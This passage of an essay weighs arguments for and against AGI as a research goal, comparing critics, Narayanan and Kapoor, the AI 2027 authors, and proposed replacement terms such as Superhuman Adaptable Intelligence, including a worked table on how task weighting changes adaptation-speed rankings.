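The objection about hype is a stronger argument against the term "AGI" than against AGI as a research goal. By early 2026, several executives had turned against the term, but some of them promised just as much using terms they preferred.

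The bigger problem with their alternative goal, "benefiting human beings", is that it is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, so it breaks their own rule about specific language. OpenAI has also claimed since its founding to work for the benefit of humanity, and this hasn't stopped it from pursuing AGI. The critics answer that we have well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. We do, but those methods assess one product at a time, so in practice the goal becomes many specific ones.

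### What a distant goal can do for a field

Much of the trouble described in the six traps is older than the current enthusiasm for AGI. The companies that invested in expert systems had a fairly specific goal, and neural networks still lost out. The critics also cite image recognition software, unrelated to AGI, that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, a fault they say was still occurring more than eight years later.

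The critics claim only that AGI aggravates such problems. Someone could test this by comparing papers presented as steps towards AGI with similar papers that aren't, and counting how many define their terms and how many have results that others can replicate. The critics report no such comparison. Generality debt does seem closely tied to AGI, though, because a team building a machine for everything has no particular users to ask for help with testing, as a team building a translation program could ask translators.

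Defenders of AGI value the unifying vision that critics distrust. Goertzel and Pennachin's book gave the few researchers who still wanted human-level machines a common name, and they later held their own conferences and started a journal. Goertzel thought the term could guide research even if it didn't define when the goal had been reached. Morris, Legg and their colleagues also keep AGI as the goal, but they propose levels so that society can link particular risks and rules to each stage.

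A distant goal can also help researchers notice what current systems lack. If every team builds a product for one job and tests it only on that job, nobody may notice that none of the products can retain information from a week earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues found this gap in GPT-5 because they started from a list of what human minds can do. Researchers seeking funding for work on memory can cite that result.

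The history of language models gives some support to both sides. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of most talk about AGI, grant in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that LLMs have made it relatively trivial to build a translation program. Developers who wanted general systems had made a specific problem much easier. But Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind these models, while trying to improve machine translation. And DeepMind, whose founders wanted AGI, is best known in science for AlphaFold, which does one specific job.

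This history is a good argument for having many goals, but AGI can be one of them. The remaining dispute is over its share of the resources. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather spread computing power more evenly than spend most of it on AGI, and a defender of AGI could accept that without giving up the goal. Carrying out the proposal would be harder, because private companies pay for much of that computing power and a conference paper can't change how they use it.

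### Whether reaching AGI would change anything

A goal is more useful if people can tell when they have reached it and if reaching it makes a difference. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say AGI meets neither condition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly changed the war and then relations between countries. They say no business or government should change its plans when a company declares that it has achieved AGI.

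Their main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. They therefore think it's a mistake to test for AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends partly on what people allow it to do. A machine might have more medical knowledge than any researcher, but it can't do the researcher's job if society forbids it to run large experiments on patients. On this view, a government could learn only afterwards that AI had met the charter's definition.

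They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A firm can hire a brilliant accountant without letting her sign cheques. They expect businesses to supervise AI for similar reasons, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to approve an AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in a study they cite already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure counts people rather than hours, so a doctor who asked one question a week could count as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of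 working hours. Kokotajlo and his colleagues answer that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

The stronger part of the reply concerns AI companies, which can use their own models immediately and with little regulation in the way. If those models greatly speed up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could happen and want early warning systems for it, but they point out that either this or AGI could come without the other. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan repeated that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He added that his framework applies only until some discontinuity, which self-improving AI might cause.

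*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out the two sides' shared views and defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if people built and deployed such systems within ten years, things "would not be normal at all". So they accept that strong AGI would matter enormously, but they don't think a company could build it in a laboratory. They treat it as a property of a system together with its environment, and they think the system would have to learn from that environment over a long time.

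This makes part of their argument true by definition. If nothing counts as AGI until it works in the outside world, no laboratory can have AGI or announce a milestone by itself. The factual question is how long the outside world would take to use a system that was already good enough. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls this the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. If the gap is twenty years, a government can wait until such a system appears to start retraining people, but if it is two years, the government has to start earlier.

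Events so far suggest that declaring the arrival of AGI changes little by itself. According to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Sam Altman said late in 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Employers couldn't learn from Brockman's and Huang's declarations in September 2026 which jobs Astra could do. The one clear exception was OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, in which the two companies had agreed that a declaration of AGI would have consequences.

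OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, such a model can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems without help. Anyone who runs a bank's computers can act on that information. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their milestone essay as "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They are probably right about AGI, but the cybersecurity rating makes this broader claim harder to believe. They could use their distinction between capability and power to reply that OpenAI can still withhold the dangerous capability. But that reply works only as long as every other company with such a model withholds it too.

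### Other names for the goal

People who want to replace the term "AGI" need to know what they were using it for. Toner finds two main uses. Some people mean that things will change abruptly once AI reaches a certain point, and others mean only that AI still has a long way to go. The specific milestones she prefers suit the first use. One is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent job losses.

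Dario Amodei avoids "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI". The AI Snake Oil essay quotes his description, which includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, acting on the internet and directing experiments. This list is more useful than one vague term because people can check each item separately. By late 2026 AI companies had a fairly good case that their systems could prove unsolved theorems, but judging the novels would take a panel of readers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the list mixes capability with power, since a laboratory decides whether to let an AI direct its experiments. Amodei could meet that objection by asking what the system could do if the laboratory let it.

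In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who later joined Microsoft, proposed the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. The name at least makes the values behind it explicit. But a machine could be superintelligent without being humanist, so anyone using the term would need a separate test for each property, which the name doesn't provide.

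According to TechRadar, Jensen Huang would ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens" (tokens are the chunks of text that AI companies charge for). Profit is easy to measure, but the article points out that scams are profitable too.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer the most developed replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they want to make the "idée fixe" of AI research. A system has SAI if it can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Since they rejected the well-known definitions of AGI as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess, SAI should have to meet the same three criteria.

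It does best on consistency, because its name doesn't claim generality, but its wording varies. The formal definition reads "any task humans can do", while the paper's abstract reads "anything important that we can do". A machine that couldn't learn to whistle might satisfy the abstract but not the definition.

SAI is more feasible than a machine that is already good at everything, because it only has to be able to learn each task when someone needs it. Taken literally, the definition is still impossible to meet, because a careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses and no machine can play it better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix that. The No Free Lunch theorem is a more serious difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against AGI, but it is about learning, so it applies at least as well to SAI, which is supposed to learn anything quickly. They can avoid it by counting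 only tasks useful in our world, but a defender of AGI can do the same.

They consider assessment a strength of SAI, but this criterion causes the most trouble. They admit that they haven't precisely defined "utility" or how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and say that the choice is largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects the measurement, as two imaginary systems show. The table gives the hours each system needs to overtake a human professional at two jobs, and the weighted average of those hours under two views of which job matters more.

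| System | Bookkeeping | Sign-language interpreting | Average if bookkeeping counts for 80% | Average if interpreting counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 90 hours | 26 hours | 74 hours |
| B | 50 hours | 40 hours | 48 hours | 42 hours |

System A adapts faster on one view and system B on the other. If companies that buy software choose the weights, bookkeeping will probably count for more, but deaf people might choose different weights. Using economic value as the standard would also bring back much of OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject.

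Speed needs a unit, because a system like GPT-6 Astra can need few actions but a lot of money. Past practice also matters, because a system that has already seen a million sets of accounts may "learn" bookkeeping in minutes. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, takes into account what a system started with, how much experience it had and how hard the new task is. Their metric mentions only speed. If they added these corrections, they would be measuring almost the same thing as Chollet.

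Goldfeder and colleagues also say that SAI points towards particular methods, such as learning from unlabelled data and building internal models of the world, both of which LeCun has promoted for years. They add that SAI doesn't require any one design and that research suffers when everyone uses the same one. Even so, a goal that favours its proponents' own methods carries some risk of a goal lottery. It would also still be one goal for the whole field, which Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors wanted to avoid.
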